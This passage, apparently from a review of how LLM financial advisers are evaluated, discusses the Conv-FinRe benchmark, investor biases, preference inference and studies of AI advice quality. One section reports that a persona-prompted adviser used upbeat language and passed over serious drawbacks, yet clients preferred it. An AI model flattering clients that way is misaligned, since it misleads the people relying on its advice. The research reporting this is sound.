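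The researchers tested this on the two smallest models. Comb@3 rose sharply for both, although the paper shows the scores only in a chart. Using the selected trades to choose the prices worked better than choosing trades and prices separately for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but not for the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

The gain was measured against a weak baseline. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs*, a survey by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), correctly describes the gain as an improvement over putting all the facts in the prompt. For these two models, that was by far the worst arrangement in the earlier paper, with Comb@3 scores of 0.02 and 0.05. The same models had scored 0.22 and 0.37 with no facts at all, and a comparison with those scores would have been a better test of whether selecting facts helps.

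### What the combined score hides

Comb@3 is stricter than either of the other scores, but it does not show why a system failed. With prices only, the 8-billion and 0.6-billion models had nearly the same Comb@3 (0.24 and 0.23), but the smaller model had a much higher Pref@3 (0.41 against 0.29) and Prof@3 (0.47 against 0.34). It more often named an asset the customer bought and more often named one that rose, but these were less often the same asset.

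The score also does not reflect the size of gains and losses. Suppose a model recommends three assets, and one rises by 1 percent while the other two each fall by 30 percent. If the customer bought the first, the list counts as a success on all three measures, although someone who put equal sums into the three would have lost almost 20 percent. The score also leaves out whether the successful asset was too risky for that customer or did worse than the market.

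The most serious limitation for judging advice is that a recommendation can succeed only if the customer bought the asset. If all of a customer's purchases lost money, no list could earn a combined success, so an adviser that recommended a suitable fund that rose by 8 percent would score zero, the same as one that recommended the losing purchases. FLARKO's training has the same bias, because it treats a profitable asset that the customer did not buy as a bad recommendation.

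## Why choices and utility part, and how to tell the causes apart

Random error alone often makes an investor's purchases differ from their utility ranking, even when the investor has no bias and the utility function leaves nothing out. In the four-stock example, where the utility ranking is B, A, D, C, an investor subject only to random error buys B just 47 percent of the time.

### Random error and the best attainable hit rate

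Random error lowers every adviser's choice recovery, but an adviser can't do better by departing from the utility ranking. Suppose an adviser swaps the top two stocks and recommends A, B, D, C. Its chance of ranking the purchased stock first falls from 47 to 30 percent, and its expected reciprocal rank falls from 0.69 to 0.60. Whenever a list ranks a less likely purchase above a more likely one, swapping them raises the expected reciprocal rank and never lowers the expected hit rate. The best list therefore sorts the stocks by their probability of purchase. In the logit, this is the utility ranking, because that probability rises with utility.

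In Conv-FinRe, Wang and colleagues describe XuanYuan3 and Qwen2.5 as good at imitating investors' noisy decisions. But they fitted the penalties with a model of choice in which the noise in one purchase doesn't help predict the noise in the next, so an adviser could match it only by luck. If a language model reliably recovers purchases better than the utility ranking does, the purchases must contain a pattern that the ranking misses, either because the utility function omits something or because the fitted penalties are wrong.

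The test requires the utility ranking's own hit rate, which is missing from the published results but can be roughly estimated from the formula. For an investor with no penalties, choosing among ten stocks whose standardised returns are spaced like typical draws from a bell curve, the utility ranking has an expected HR@1 of 0.35 and an expected HR@3 of 0.68. XuanYuan3 scored 0.54 and 0.69. Larger penalties usually spread the utilities further apart, which makes purchases more predictable, but a spread wide enough to raise the expected HR@1 to 0.54 would also raise the expected HR@3 to about 0.84. XuanYuan3 ranked the purchased stock second or third in only 15 percent of tasks, about half as often as this calculation implies. It tended to rank that stock either first or below third, as a program that repeated an investor's favourite would.

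Llama came closest to the utility ranking and XuanYuan3 was furthest from it, yet XuanYuan3 recovered far more of the investors' purchases. If the purchases followed the utility formula, we would expect Llama to recover more. The comparison isn't conclusive, because XuanYuan3 may have been closer to the investors' true penalties than the fitted penalties were, but it makes pure noise an unlikely explanation for the mismatch between purchases and utility.

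Apparent noise also depends on what the researcher can see. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually interpret the random part of a choice model as information that the person has and the observer lacks. Someone who always takes their best option can therefore look erratic to the observer. For example, an investor who passes over B because the rent is due next week has made no error, but the fitted model treats that choice as one.

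Noise can also make two measures of the same preference seem to conflict. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares people's choices between safe and risky options with the values they put on those options. The two methods can give different answers, but after allowing for noise, the paper could not reject the hypothesis that preferences were the same under both methods in most of the experiments it examined. Even under its strictest assumptions, stable preferences were compatible with half of all possible combinations of results. Evaluators should therefore compare a gap between two scores with the gap that noise alone would produce.

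### Biases in trading records

There is good evidence that investors depart from sound strategy in systematic ways. *Are investors reluctant to realize their losses?* (Odean, 1998) analysed 10,000 accounts at a large discount broker and found that investors were much more likely to sell shares that had risen than shares that had fallen, a pattern economists call the disposition effect. Neither a wish to rebalance the portfolio nor the higher cost of trading low-priced shares explained it.

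Part of the effect can be mechanical. An investor may place a limit order, an instruction to sell only if the price reaches a chosen level. That level is normally above the current price, so the order goes through after a rise and is recorded as another winner sold. *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices* (De Winne, Palan and Luong, 2026) tested this in a laboratory and found that limit orders can bias the usual measures, but that these measures still give useful information about how strongly each investor is inclined to sell winners over losers.

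Frequent trading is harder to interpret. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 American households from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year, while the average household earned 16.4 percent and the market returned 17.9 percent. Barber and Odean attributed the heavy trading to overconfidence.

Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, reproduced the pattern with households that make no mistakes. In their model, each household holds bonds and shares. Trading bonds is free, but each share trade costs roughly $60 plus a small percentage. When a household's income falls, it spends its bonds first and sells shares only if the shortfall is large. Households that suffer more such shocks trade more, pay more in trading costs and earn lower net returns. Adding overconfidence or other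 false beliefs did not improve the model's fit to trades between shares and bonds.

The model leaves out switches from one share to another, the trades that matter most for an adviser ranking shares. When Bonaparte and colleagues tried to match figures that included such switches, allowing for false beliefs modestly improved the fit. Their result therefore doesn't rule out overconfidence, but it shows that two very different explanations can fit the same trading records, one in which investors err and one in which they cope sensibly with bad luck.

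Neither of these biases can explain much of the gap in Conv-FinRe, because the benchmark records only purchases, one at every step. Chasing recent winners does affect buying, but the utility function rewards last week's return, so this bias would bring an investor's purchases closer to the utility ranking and make them look more rational.

### Aims the function leaves out

An investor's other holdings can change what they do with a stock. An, Engelberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Portfolio-Driven Disposition Effect*, found this in American and Chinese trading records and in experiments in both countries. The American records, from about 78,000 households, show how often investors sold a stock on a given day:

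| | Portfolio at a gain | Portfolio at a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at a gain | 0.24% | 0.40% |
| Stock at a loss | 0.20% | 0.19% |

When the whole portfolio was down, investors were about twice as likely to sell a winner as a loser. When it was up, the difference nearly disappeared. An and colleagues found similar results when comparing investors who had bought the same stock on the same day and were deciding whether to sell it on the same later day. Only the rest of their portfolios differed, so a formula that scores each stock separately could not have predicted their different decisions, whatever penalties it included.

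An and colleagues ruled out tax and rebalancing as explanations and concluded that investors judge gains and losses both stock by stock and across the portfolio. Other responses to existing holdings are sensible, such as buying a volatile stock that tends to rise when the others fall. A researcher could tell these responses apart from reactions to gains and losses by giving people the same menu with different starting portfolios. Investors who want diversification should respond to how each stock moves with what they already own, but not to whether those holdings have gained or lost since they bought them, apart from any effect on their tax or wealth.

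Reducing tax is another aim that can look like a bias or hide one. Selling a losing share can reduce a tax bill, and American investors do sell more of their losers in December, as the tax year ends. For the rest of the year, the disposition effect tends to increase their tax. Bazley, Moore and Vosse (2022), in *Taxing the Disposition Effect*, made taxes more noticeable to participants in an experimental market. This reduced the disposition effect by 22 to 47 percent and left participants with more money, without making them trade more. The result suggests that part of the effect was an oversight, because a reminder about tax should have made little difference to people knowingly pursuing some other aim.

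Ethical aims need a different test, because the investor may be willing to lose money for them. If an investor refuses to buy ExxonMobil, the researcher could offer other oil companies with different returns and risks. Someone who refuses them all probably objects to the industry, while someone who buys one of the others may have disliked ExxonMobil's recent price movements. Researchers can't separate these motives with Conv-FinRe, because its ten companies come from ten different sectors. Its investors also traded in a simulator for six weeks, so tax and the need for cash probably mattered much less to them than they do to real savers.

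### Habit and limited attention

When an investor buys out of habit, a rule that ranks the previous purchase first can predict the next purchase better than the utility ranking does. Suppose the investor in the four-stock example automatically repeats the previous purchase half the time and otherwise chooses by the logit. Over time, the investor buys each stock as often as without the habit, so the utility ranking's hit rate remains 47 percent. The previous-purchase rule is right 67 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without the habit. It becomes more accurate than the utility ranking once the investor repeats purchases automatically about 19 percent of the time.

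An investor who often buys Tesla may do so out of habit or because they like Tesla, and the order of the purchases can help distinguish the two. The investor who bought Tesla twelve times and then Verizon eleven times repeated the previous purchase 21 times out of a possible 22. The same 23 purchases in random order would average 10.5 repeats. A steady liking for both companies would not explain such long runs.

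Market conditions might lead an investor to buy the same stock repeatedly even without habit. Two consecutive weekly windows in Conv-FinRe share six of their seven days, so a stock that ranks highly at one step will usually rank highly at the next. The investor's purchases should therefore be compared with purchases simulated from the fitted formula, which would include repeats caused by the market. More repeats than in the simulations would be evidence of habit, or of some other influence that persists from day to day.

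People may also buy what they know because comparing everything else takes effort. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a person can choose two options about equally often either because they are close in value or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. The logit treats both cases as a small difference in utility.

This can even reverse the fitted order. In an example of Xing's, option A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B, and A over C, 60 percent of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see. They choose B over C 88 percent of the time, because that difference is obvious. Most people choose the better option in every comparison, yet the two-option version of the logit ranks B above A, because B beats C by such a large margin. More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

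A steady pull towards familiar options causes a different problem, because the logit can fit it well by giving familiar stocks higher scores. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the scores measure what the investor would want after careful thought.

### Changing preferences and mistaken beliefs

Conv-FinRe keeps each investor's two penalties fixed, but experience can change how people respond to gains and losses. The website The Evidence-Based Investor describes a study by Yeung and colleagues (2025) that followed 189,530 Chinese investors through the boom and crash of 2013 to 2016. Past losses strengthened the disposition effect by around 10 percent, and past gains weakened it by about as much.

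The obvious check is to fit the penalties separately to the first and second halves of each investor's record, but Conv-FinRe has too few purchases for this to work well. In the four-stock example, halving the number of purchases raises the standard error of λ from about 0.47 to about 0.66, so the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 0.94. An investor's λ would have to change by about 1.8, from indifference to strong aversion, before the difference was statistically clear. Averaging over ten investors could reveal a smaller shift, but only if most of them moved in the same direction.

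Better data might not be enough to tell the causes apart, because different mixtures of preferences can produce the same choices. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) considers a person whose preferences vary with circumstances that the observer cannot see. If the person always follows expected utility, weighting each outcome's utility by its probability, the observer can recover the mixture from the person's choices among gambles. This is still possible if the person also dislikes disappointment, which adds one parameter, but not for a broader class of preferences.

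People may also change their minds predictably as a date approaches. Someone might prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but take £100 today over £110 tomorrow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that such a person's behaviour alone is not enough to work out their best course of action. An investor who plans to hold shares for twenty years but sells them early to pay for a holiday presents the same problem.

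Beliefs are just as hard to separate from preferences. In mean-variance theory, an investor who puts 60 percent of their savings in a fund with a variance of 0.04 might have a risk tolerance of 0.4 and expect a return of 6 percent, or have a risk tolerance of 0.8 and expect 3 percent. The holding reveals only the product of the two. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that the economist Charles Manski drew attention to this general problem in 2004. The difference matters to an adviser because a cautious person with an inflated forecast needs better information, while a bold person with a modest forecast may not need any.

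### The influence of earlier advice

Advice can't explain the gap in Conv-FinRe, because the participants had no adviser when they bought their shares. Advice could easily matter on a real platform, where a purchase may follow an earlier recommendation. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (Theerthala) cites a finding by Winder and colleagues (2024) that advice from language models increases the risk of investors' portfolios by reinforcing biases such as chasing trends and concentrating on one region.

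Bonaparte and colleagues include misleading advice in a version of their model. A household receives a worthless signal, for example from an adviser, believes that it predicts returns, and trades on it. Anyone who saw only the household's trades could mistake its trust in the adviser for overconfidence in its own forecasts.

A platform could measure the influence of advice by randomly varying what similar customers are told and comparing what they buy. Gupta studied an accidental change of instructions that came close to such an experiment. At a minimum, the platform should record what each customer saw before each purchase, so that researchers can compare customers who had advice with those who did not.

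### Why choices can't separate a bias from a preference

Many of these tests narrow down the possible explanations for the investor's choices. Without some assumption about how people make mistakes, no number of choices would be enough to separate what an investor wants from their mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which includes all their biases and turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

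Consider an investor who buys B whenever it is available. At least three accounts fit this perfectly:

- The investor likes B best and chooses well.
- The investor likes B least and chooses as badly as possible.
- The investor has no preferences and buys B automatically.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more choices doesn't help. This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inferring preferences. If a person always chooses well, an observer can resolve most of that ambiguity by watching them in enough different situations.

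Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation also fails to rule out the account in which the investor tries to do badly, absurd as that account seems. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any sensible account becomes its opposite if we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner minimise it instead of maximising it, which adds almost nothing to the program. An account in which the investor has no preferences is among the simplest possible.

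A realistic account is longer, since it has to specify each bias and how strong it is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the realistic account is short. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that, to separate biases from preferences, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

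Conv-FinRe makes assumptions of this kind. It fixes the weight on recent return at plus 1, which rules out an investor who wants to lose money, and it treats every departure from the fitted utility as random. The first assumption is easy to accept, but the second is much more doubtful given the evidence from trading records.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) is the best-known attempt to learn people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such work promising, but it too needs a starting assumption, such as that the person is close to rational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that without limits on the kinds of error people can make, there is no guarantee that a program will learn the right ones. Listing the known biases in advance sets such limits, but the list may be incomplete.

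Inferring an investor's preferences from their choices can require only a fairly weak assumption. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that if a person picks the option they prefer more than half the time in every comparison, enough choices will reveal their preferences. This condition allows for a lot of random error, but not for an investor who buys the more familiar of two funds 70 percent of the time when the other would suit them better.

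*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating fitted preferences as a measure of welfare unless there is a reason to. A formula can predict purchases very well without measuring what is good for the investor.

### Evidence beyond the choices

Asking investors for their reasons provides some of the missing information. In *Taming the Bias Zoo*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 10,000 Chinese investors about why they traded and matched each investor's answers to their account at the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. The answers were broadly consistent with behaviour. For example, people who said they enjoyed gambling bought more lottery-like stocks, and those who said they were more risk-averse held less volatile ones.

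Liu and colleagues then compared all the proposed reasons for heavy trading at once. A taste for gambling and a belief that one has better information than other investors were the strongest predictors of who traded most, though only 37 percent of respondents endorsed the first and 18 percent the second. Several other reasons each had the support of over 60 percent but were poor predictors. The thrill of novelty and volatility seemed important when they tested it alone, but it had little effect once they accounted for the other reasons.

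A measure of gambling based on trades alone predicted turnover better than the survey did, but it was also correlated with several other motives. The survey answers were noisier but more specific. A benchmark could use purchases to measure how strongly a motive affects behaviour and survey answers to help identify the motive.

Another way to look for mistakes is to give people information and see whether they choose differently. Liu and colleagues showed half their respondents an illustrated message about how trading costs reduce returns, and it made no difference to how much they traded afterwards. Ignorance of costs was probably not the main reason for their trading, although a single message may have been too weak to change behaviour. Tax reminders had a larger effect in Bazley and colleagues' experiment, but participants there traded in a market designed for the experiment and could act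 on the reminder at once.

To measure beliefs, a researcher can ask investors to forecast each stock before they buy. Small bets make the answers more reliable. Suppose an investor is indifferent between £20 if Tesla rises next week and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of £20. They then seem to put Tesla's chance of rising at about 60 percent, unless they dislike bets with unknown odds. The researcher can then use the forecasts in the utility function instead of last week's returns, and see whether the purchases still look irrational.

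Timing can reveal limited attention. Xing uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate how response times and eye movements provide information that choices don't. If Conv-FinRe's simulator had recorded which companies each participant looked at, Wang and colleagues could have distinguished stocks the participant rejected from those the participant never considered.

### Checks on the benchmark

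Several checks need only the existing purchases and prices. One is to fit the penalties to each investor's early purchases and test how well the utility ranking recovers later ones. The test could begin at the tenth step and refit the penalties to all earlier purchases at each step, so that the estimates improve as the record grows. If the utility ranking did no better than the momentum ranking, the personal penalties would have added nothing useful for prediction.

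The fitted formula also implies a hit rate, which is the average probability it gives to the top stock over all 230 tasks. Researchers could compare this with how often investors bought the top stock. If the formula implied 45 percent and investors bought it only 25 percent of the time, the kind of random error the formula assumes would not explain the gap.

Simulating investors who follow the formula would show how much these figures vary by chance. Running a language model on some of their records would be especially informative, because the true utility ranking would then be the best possible predictor of their choices. If the model consistently beat the fitted ranking, that would show how much errors in the penalties matter.

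Researchers can also give simulated investors known faults. If the investor in the four-stock example repeats half of all purchases automatically, the fitted penalties will still be right on average. But 23 purchases will contain only about as much information as eight independent ones, and the standard error of λ will rise from 0.47 to about 0.8. Other faults, such as a preference for familiar companies, would bias the penalties. Simulating each fault would show whether the benchmark can detect it or would wrongly measure it as a taste for risk.

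Researchers should also vary the utility function. They could estimate the weight on return from the data, use a month of prices instead of a week, or add a term for how each stock moves with the investor's existing holdings. If Llama's lead in uNDCG disappeared under an equally reasonable function, the lead would reflect the formula more than the model's ability to advise. With only 23 purchases per investor, any additional terms would probably have to be the same for everyone.

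Adding a term for the previous purchase would test for habit. If the term improved predictions of later purchases, habit or something like it would be part of the explanation. The term should not automatically be included in the reference ranking, since few people would want an adviser to recommend a stock merely because they bought it yesterday. The previous purchase would also provide the missing baseline, a list with that stock first and the others in order of utility. If a model can't beat this list on choice recovery, its score is not evidence that it understands the investor.

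Finally, the margins of error should reflect the number of investors. The usual method is to draw ten investors at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, keep each one's 23 purchases together, recalculate the scores, and repeat the process thousands of times. If results for the same investor had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the 230 tasks would be equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the margin of error for an HR@1 near 0.5 would be 0.08 instead of 0.03.

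It would also help to count the investors for whom each model recovered more purchases. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to one between XuanYuan3 and Llama would occur only about 2 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as eight to two about 11 percent. Neither method accounts for all ten investors having traded in the same six weeks, so only a new set of purchases from a different market could show whether the results hold more widely.

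## Marking advice by outside standards and by what investors do next

Conv-FinRe's standard would still come from the investor's own behaviour even if the penalties were fitted better. Other researchers have marked AI advisers against a financial expert's judgement, against economic theory, and by what simulated investors do after receiving the advice. None of these tests needs a record of the client's past purchases.

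### Clients' rankings against an expert's

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, ran a laboratory study with 64 people from a university, 60 of whom produced usable data. Each participant read a story of 150 to 200 words about an investor, such as a cautious saver who wants regular dividends, and answered an AI adviser's questions as that person would. Participants then discussed four companies with the adviser, in a separate conversation for each, and ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in them. The adviser, Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was meant to inform participants about each company, so the study marks the participant's ranking after the advice, whereas Conv-FinRe marks the model's own ranking.

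Each story contained three preferences, such as a favoured industry or steady dividends. A financial expert scored each company from 0 to 3 by how many of these it satisfied, and the scores gave the reference ranking. By this standard, an investment is good if it has the features the client wants, whatever happens to its price.

Takayanagi and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rho, which has the same range as Kendall's tau. For four stocks with no ties,

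rho = 1 − (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ 10

In the four-stock example, every stock in the momentum ranking (A, B, C, D) is one place away from its position in the utility ranking (B, A, D, C). The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 0.6. The clients' average agreement with the expert was much lower than this:

| Adviser | All clients | Preferences captured | Preferences missed |
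|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | | |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

A personalised adviser received a summary of the client's answers to its earlier questions. The researchers counted the client's preferences as captured if more than half of them were correct in the summary. The first two rows come from 29 participants who each tried both advisers, and the last two from another 31.

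The groups are small, and a ranking of only four stocks is a noisy measure. For random rankings, an average over 29 people has a standard error of about 0.11, so clients of the unpersonalised adviser did little better than chance. Clients of the personalised adviser clearly did better than chance, but their lead of 0.20 over the unpersonalised group is not statistically significant. The lead is significant only for clients whose preferences the adviser had captured.

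Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser with the wrong preferences actively directs clients to the wrong assets. The published averages imply that the −0.23 comes from only about seven people. Its standard error is therefore about 0.22, so these clients may have ranked at random. They may also have misunderstood the story they were acting out. Someone who confuses two kinds of share will give the adviser wrong answers and then rank the companies badly, whatever the adviser tells them. Checking how the same people ranked stocks with the unpersonalised adviser would help separate these explanations.

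No group ranked the stocks without an adviser, so the study can't show whether talking to one was better than reading a page of facts. A human expert provided a comparison for the interviews but did not go on to discuss stocks with clients.

### What the clients noticed

Participants rated each adviser from 1 to 7 on seven qualities. The personalised adviser scored 5.72 for understanding their needs, and the unpersonalised one scored 5.76. The personalised adviser scored significantly higher for providing the financial knowledge participants needed, but the ratings for the other six qualities did not differ significantly.

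The extroverted and conscientious advisers differed only in the personality the researchers told the model to adopt. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted one again (5.46 versus 4.89), although its clients' rankings were further from the expert's. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words and gave a more balanced account.

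Takayanagi and colleagues warn that clients may trust the adviser that serves them worse, but it is safer to conclude that clients' ratings were a poor guide to how well they ended up ranking the stocks. The preference for the extroverted adviser is statistically clear, but the difference in ranking quality (0.12 against 0.26) is about as large as its standard error. The participants had no money at stake and took their preferences from a story. Real clients might be quicker to notice advice that conflicted with their wishes, or might find those wishes harder to put into words.

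*Fund2Persona* (2026) replaces the client's rating with a blinded judge's. It builds simulated investors from the records of the Greek bank's customers and gives each one a five-turn conversation with an adviser matched to their profile, a generic adviser or a mismatched one. The judge compares the conversations in pairs. The matched adviser did better than the generic one, which *Fund2Persona* attributes to more concrete and personal guidance. Using a judge avoids relying on inexperienced clients, but a judge who reads only the conversation can't tell whether the investor would understand the advice or act on it.

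### Finding out what a client wants

Before it could personalise its advice, the adviser had to learn the client's three preferences by asking questions. On average, it recorded 70 percent of them correctly, compared with 85 percent for a human expert given the same instructions and 50 percent for guessing. The adviser matched the expert with clients who wanted growth and came close with cautious ones, but with those who wanted risky, undervalued shares it got 53 percent right, compared with the expert's 89 percent. The expert spoke to only three clients of each type, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

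Some of the errors arose because clients mixed up growth shares (companies that investors expect to expand quickly) and value shares (companies that look cheap). The model also recorded preferences that clients had not expressed, especially when their answers were hesitant or contradictory. One client wanted companies that sell non-essential goods but also wanted shares that don't rise and fall with the economy, although sales of such goods do. An adviser needs to notice contradictions like this and ask about them, and Takayanagi and colleagues suggest adding a way to detect them.

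A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but an answer can be unreliable even when it is recorded perfectly. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. On a four-level scale, 41 percent chose a different level the second time. The researchers described 800 of these households twice to each of seven models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changing only the answer about risk.

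When the answer had changed, the share of savings that the models recommended putting in stocks moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The models' advice therefore depended heavily on an answer that people do not give consistently.

Some movement is reasonable, since people's attitudes do change and the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much is justified from two figures. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth already accounted for 0.21 of the variation in answers. If the rest of the disagreement is noise, the weight that an answer deserves is

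(0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

When a client moves up one level on the scale, the adviser should therefore raise its estimate of their attitude by only a third of a level. This discount would shrink the swings in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. The calculation treats real changes of mind as noise, so it probably discounts the answers too much. But the models' advice moved by a similar amount when it was based on a second set of answers, which people gave six months apart with no crisis in between.

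Warning the models that the client's answer was noisy made some of them steadier, but it also moved their advice to cautious clients towards a standard portfolio. People unwilling to take any risk were advised to hold 22 percent in stocks instead of 4 percent. Having the models ask a clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test where the client then corrected a mistaken answer, one question reduced the average swing in the advice from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still changed their advice when the client confirmed that their attitude had changed. Real clients may be less reliable than scripted ones at spotting their own mistakes.

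This kind of test is easy to run on any adviser because it requires no opinion about the right advice. But an adviser that told everyone to hold 60 percent in stocks would pass it perfectly, so Bakshi and colleagues also compare the swing with how much the advice varies between people.

Suitable advice requires more than a consistent answer about risk. *One Size Fits None* (2026) distinguishes a client's willingness to take risk from their capacity for it, which depends on their resources, how long they can invest and how soon they might need the money. It found that models based their recommendations mainly on stated willingness and largely neglected the rest of the client's situation. Letting the models search the web helped somewhat. In an extreme case, Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households with the lowest possible willingness to take risk, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash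 recommended no stocks for any of them, regardless of age or wealth.

### A lifetime of following the advice

Life-cycle theory provides a standard that does take account of age, income and savings. In the version that Choukhmane and colleagues use, a person chooses how much to spend each year, and how to invest the rest, so as to maximise the expected value of

sum over years t of βᵗ × (spending in year t)^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

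where the sum covers the years the person is alive. β (beta) is the weight given to next year relative to this year, usually a little below 1. γ (gamma, unrelated to Conv-FinRe's penalty for drawdown) measures aversion to risk. If γ is 5, a year at half the usual spending does about 19 times as much harm as a year at one and a half times the usual spending does good. Someone with these preferences should save in good years and draw on their savings in bad ones.

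To compare advice with this theory, the researchers asked roughly 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot about their situation, their spending and their investments. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Each year, the simulation took a message from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the reply into amounts of money. The simulation then applied that year's investment returns and any change in pay or employment.

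In one example, a 22-year-old with an income of $29,480 and no savings asks how to start investing. The model's recommendations include an emergency fund and a broad index fund. The second model converts this advice into $22,847 of spending, $1,000 in safe assets and $5,633 in diversified stocks. A year later, the stocks are worth $6,247 and the person, whose pay has risen to $36,528, asks again.

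Following the advice would move most respondents closer to the theory. A third of them held no stocks, whereas more than 99 percent of the simulated people who followed the advice eventually invested in stocks, mostly through diversified funds. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. The model also recommended holding less in stocks after age 45, as the theory does, but its recommended decline was less steep.

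The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with a detailed "academic" prompt that gave the model all the relevant figures and asked for professional advice based on life-cycle planning:

| | People's own prompts | Academic prompt | Life-cycle theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings rates that are multiples of 10% | 31% | 15% | No clustering |
| Retirement withdrawals within 4% of wealth | Over 85% | 9% | Almost none |
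| Fall in spending after job loss | About 50% | Smaller | Almost none |
| Portfolio drift left uncorrected | All | All | None |

The model advised simulated people who lost their jobs to cut spending by about as much as their income had fallen, even if they had ample savings. The better prompt reduced this problem and the reliance on round numbers, but it had no effect on portfolio drift. For example, if someone holds 60 percent in stocks and 40 percent in bonds, and stocks rise by a fifth, stocks then make up about 64 percent of the portfolio. Under the theory, the investor should sell enough stock to return to 60 percent, but the model's advice usually left the share at 64. Choukhmane and colleagues suspect this happened because the model mostly advised people where to put new savings and seldom mentioned what they already had. Earlier research found that real investors correct about half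 of such drift.

The researchers also used a form of inverse optimisation to find the β and γ implied by the adviser's recommendations. For people's own prompts, γ was 5.2, a fairly ordinary level of caution, but β was 1.044. Taken literally, this means that spending next year matters more than spending today, a preference few people have. The high level of saving recommended may have been a correction for people's tendency to save too little. With the academic prompt, β fell to a more plausible 0.99.

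Advice that departs from the theory isn't always wrong. The theory recommends very high shares of stocks for young people because it treats their future wages as a fairly safe asset, while GPT-5.2 told them to build an emergency fund first. If wages tend to fall when the stock market does, GPT-5.2's caution is more sensible. The theoretical benchmark also ignores differences in taste, because it gives everyone the same β and γ. It therefore doesn't test whether advice fits a client's attitude to risk, which Conv-FinRe is meant to measure, though it does test whether advice fits the client's circumstances, which Conv-FinRe's utility function leaves out.

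The result also depends on the kind of question people ask. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several models for stock recommendations every day. The resulting portfolios were undiversified, favoured large companies, recent winners and firms in the news, and earned no statistically significant excess return. In the life-cycle simulation, where people asked what to do with their money, individual stocks averaged only 2 to 3 percent of financial wealth among those who held any. Conv-FinRe requires a ranking of ten individual stocks, which excludes the diversified fund that GPT-5.2 would probably have recommended otherwise.

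### How much depends on who asks

Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation using messages from one group of respondents at a time, keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same in each run. With women's messages, simulated wealth at 60 was 4.1 percent lower than with men's, because the model recommended 3.5 percentage points less in stocks and other risky assets. Messages from people with low financial literacy also led to 4.1 percent less wealth than messages from those with high literacy. For people who had never used AI for financial advice, the shortfall was 5.7 percent, almost entirely because the model advised them to save less.

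Women might receive different advice because they ask different questions or because the model treats them differently. To separate these effects, the researchers took the 83 percent of messages that did not mention the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The model recommended 0.92 points less in risky assets in response to messages written by women, whichever label they carried. The female label lowered the recommended share by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the message. About two-thirds of the difference therefore came from the questions and one-third from how the model responded to the stated gender.

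Vereckey describes this as a split of the gap in wealth, but the experiment measured recommended investments, and Choukhmane and colleagues describe it as a split of the gap in those recommendations in the later version of their paper. The two effects add up to only 1.46 points, less than half the 3.5-point gap in the full set of messages. The split may be different for people who mention their gender without prompting, since the gap among them was much larger.

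A difference caused by the gender label could be a stereotype or a reasonable inference from, say, women's longer life expectancy. The experiment can show that the model responds to gender, but not which explanation is right. Conv-FinRe can't show whether a model responds to gender, because it never gives the model two versions of the same client.

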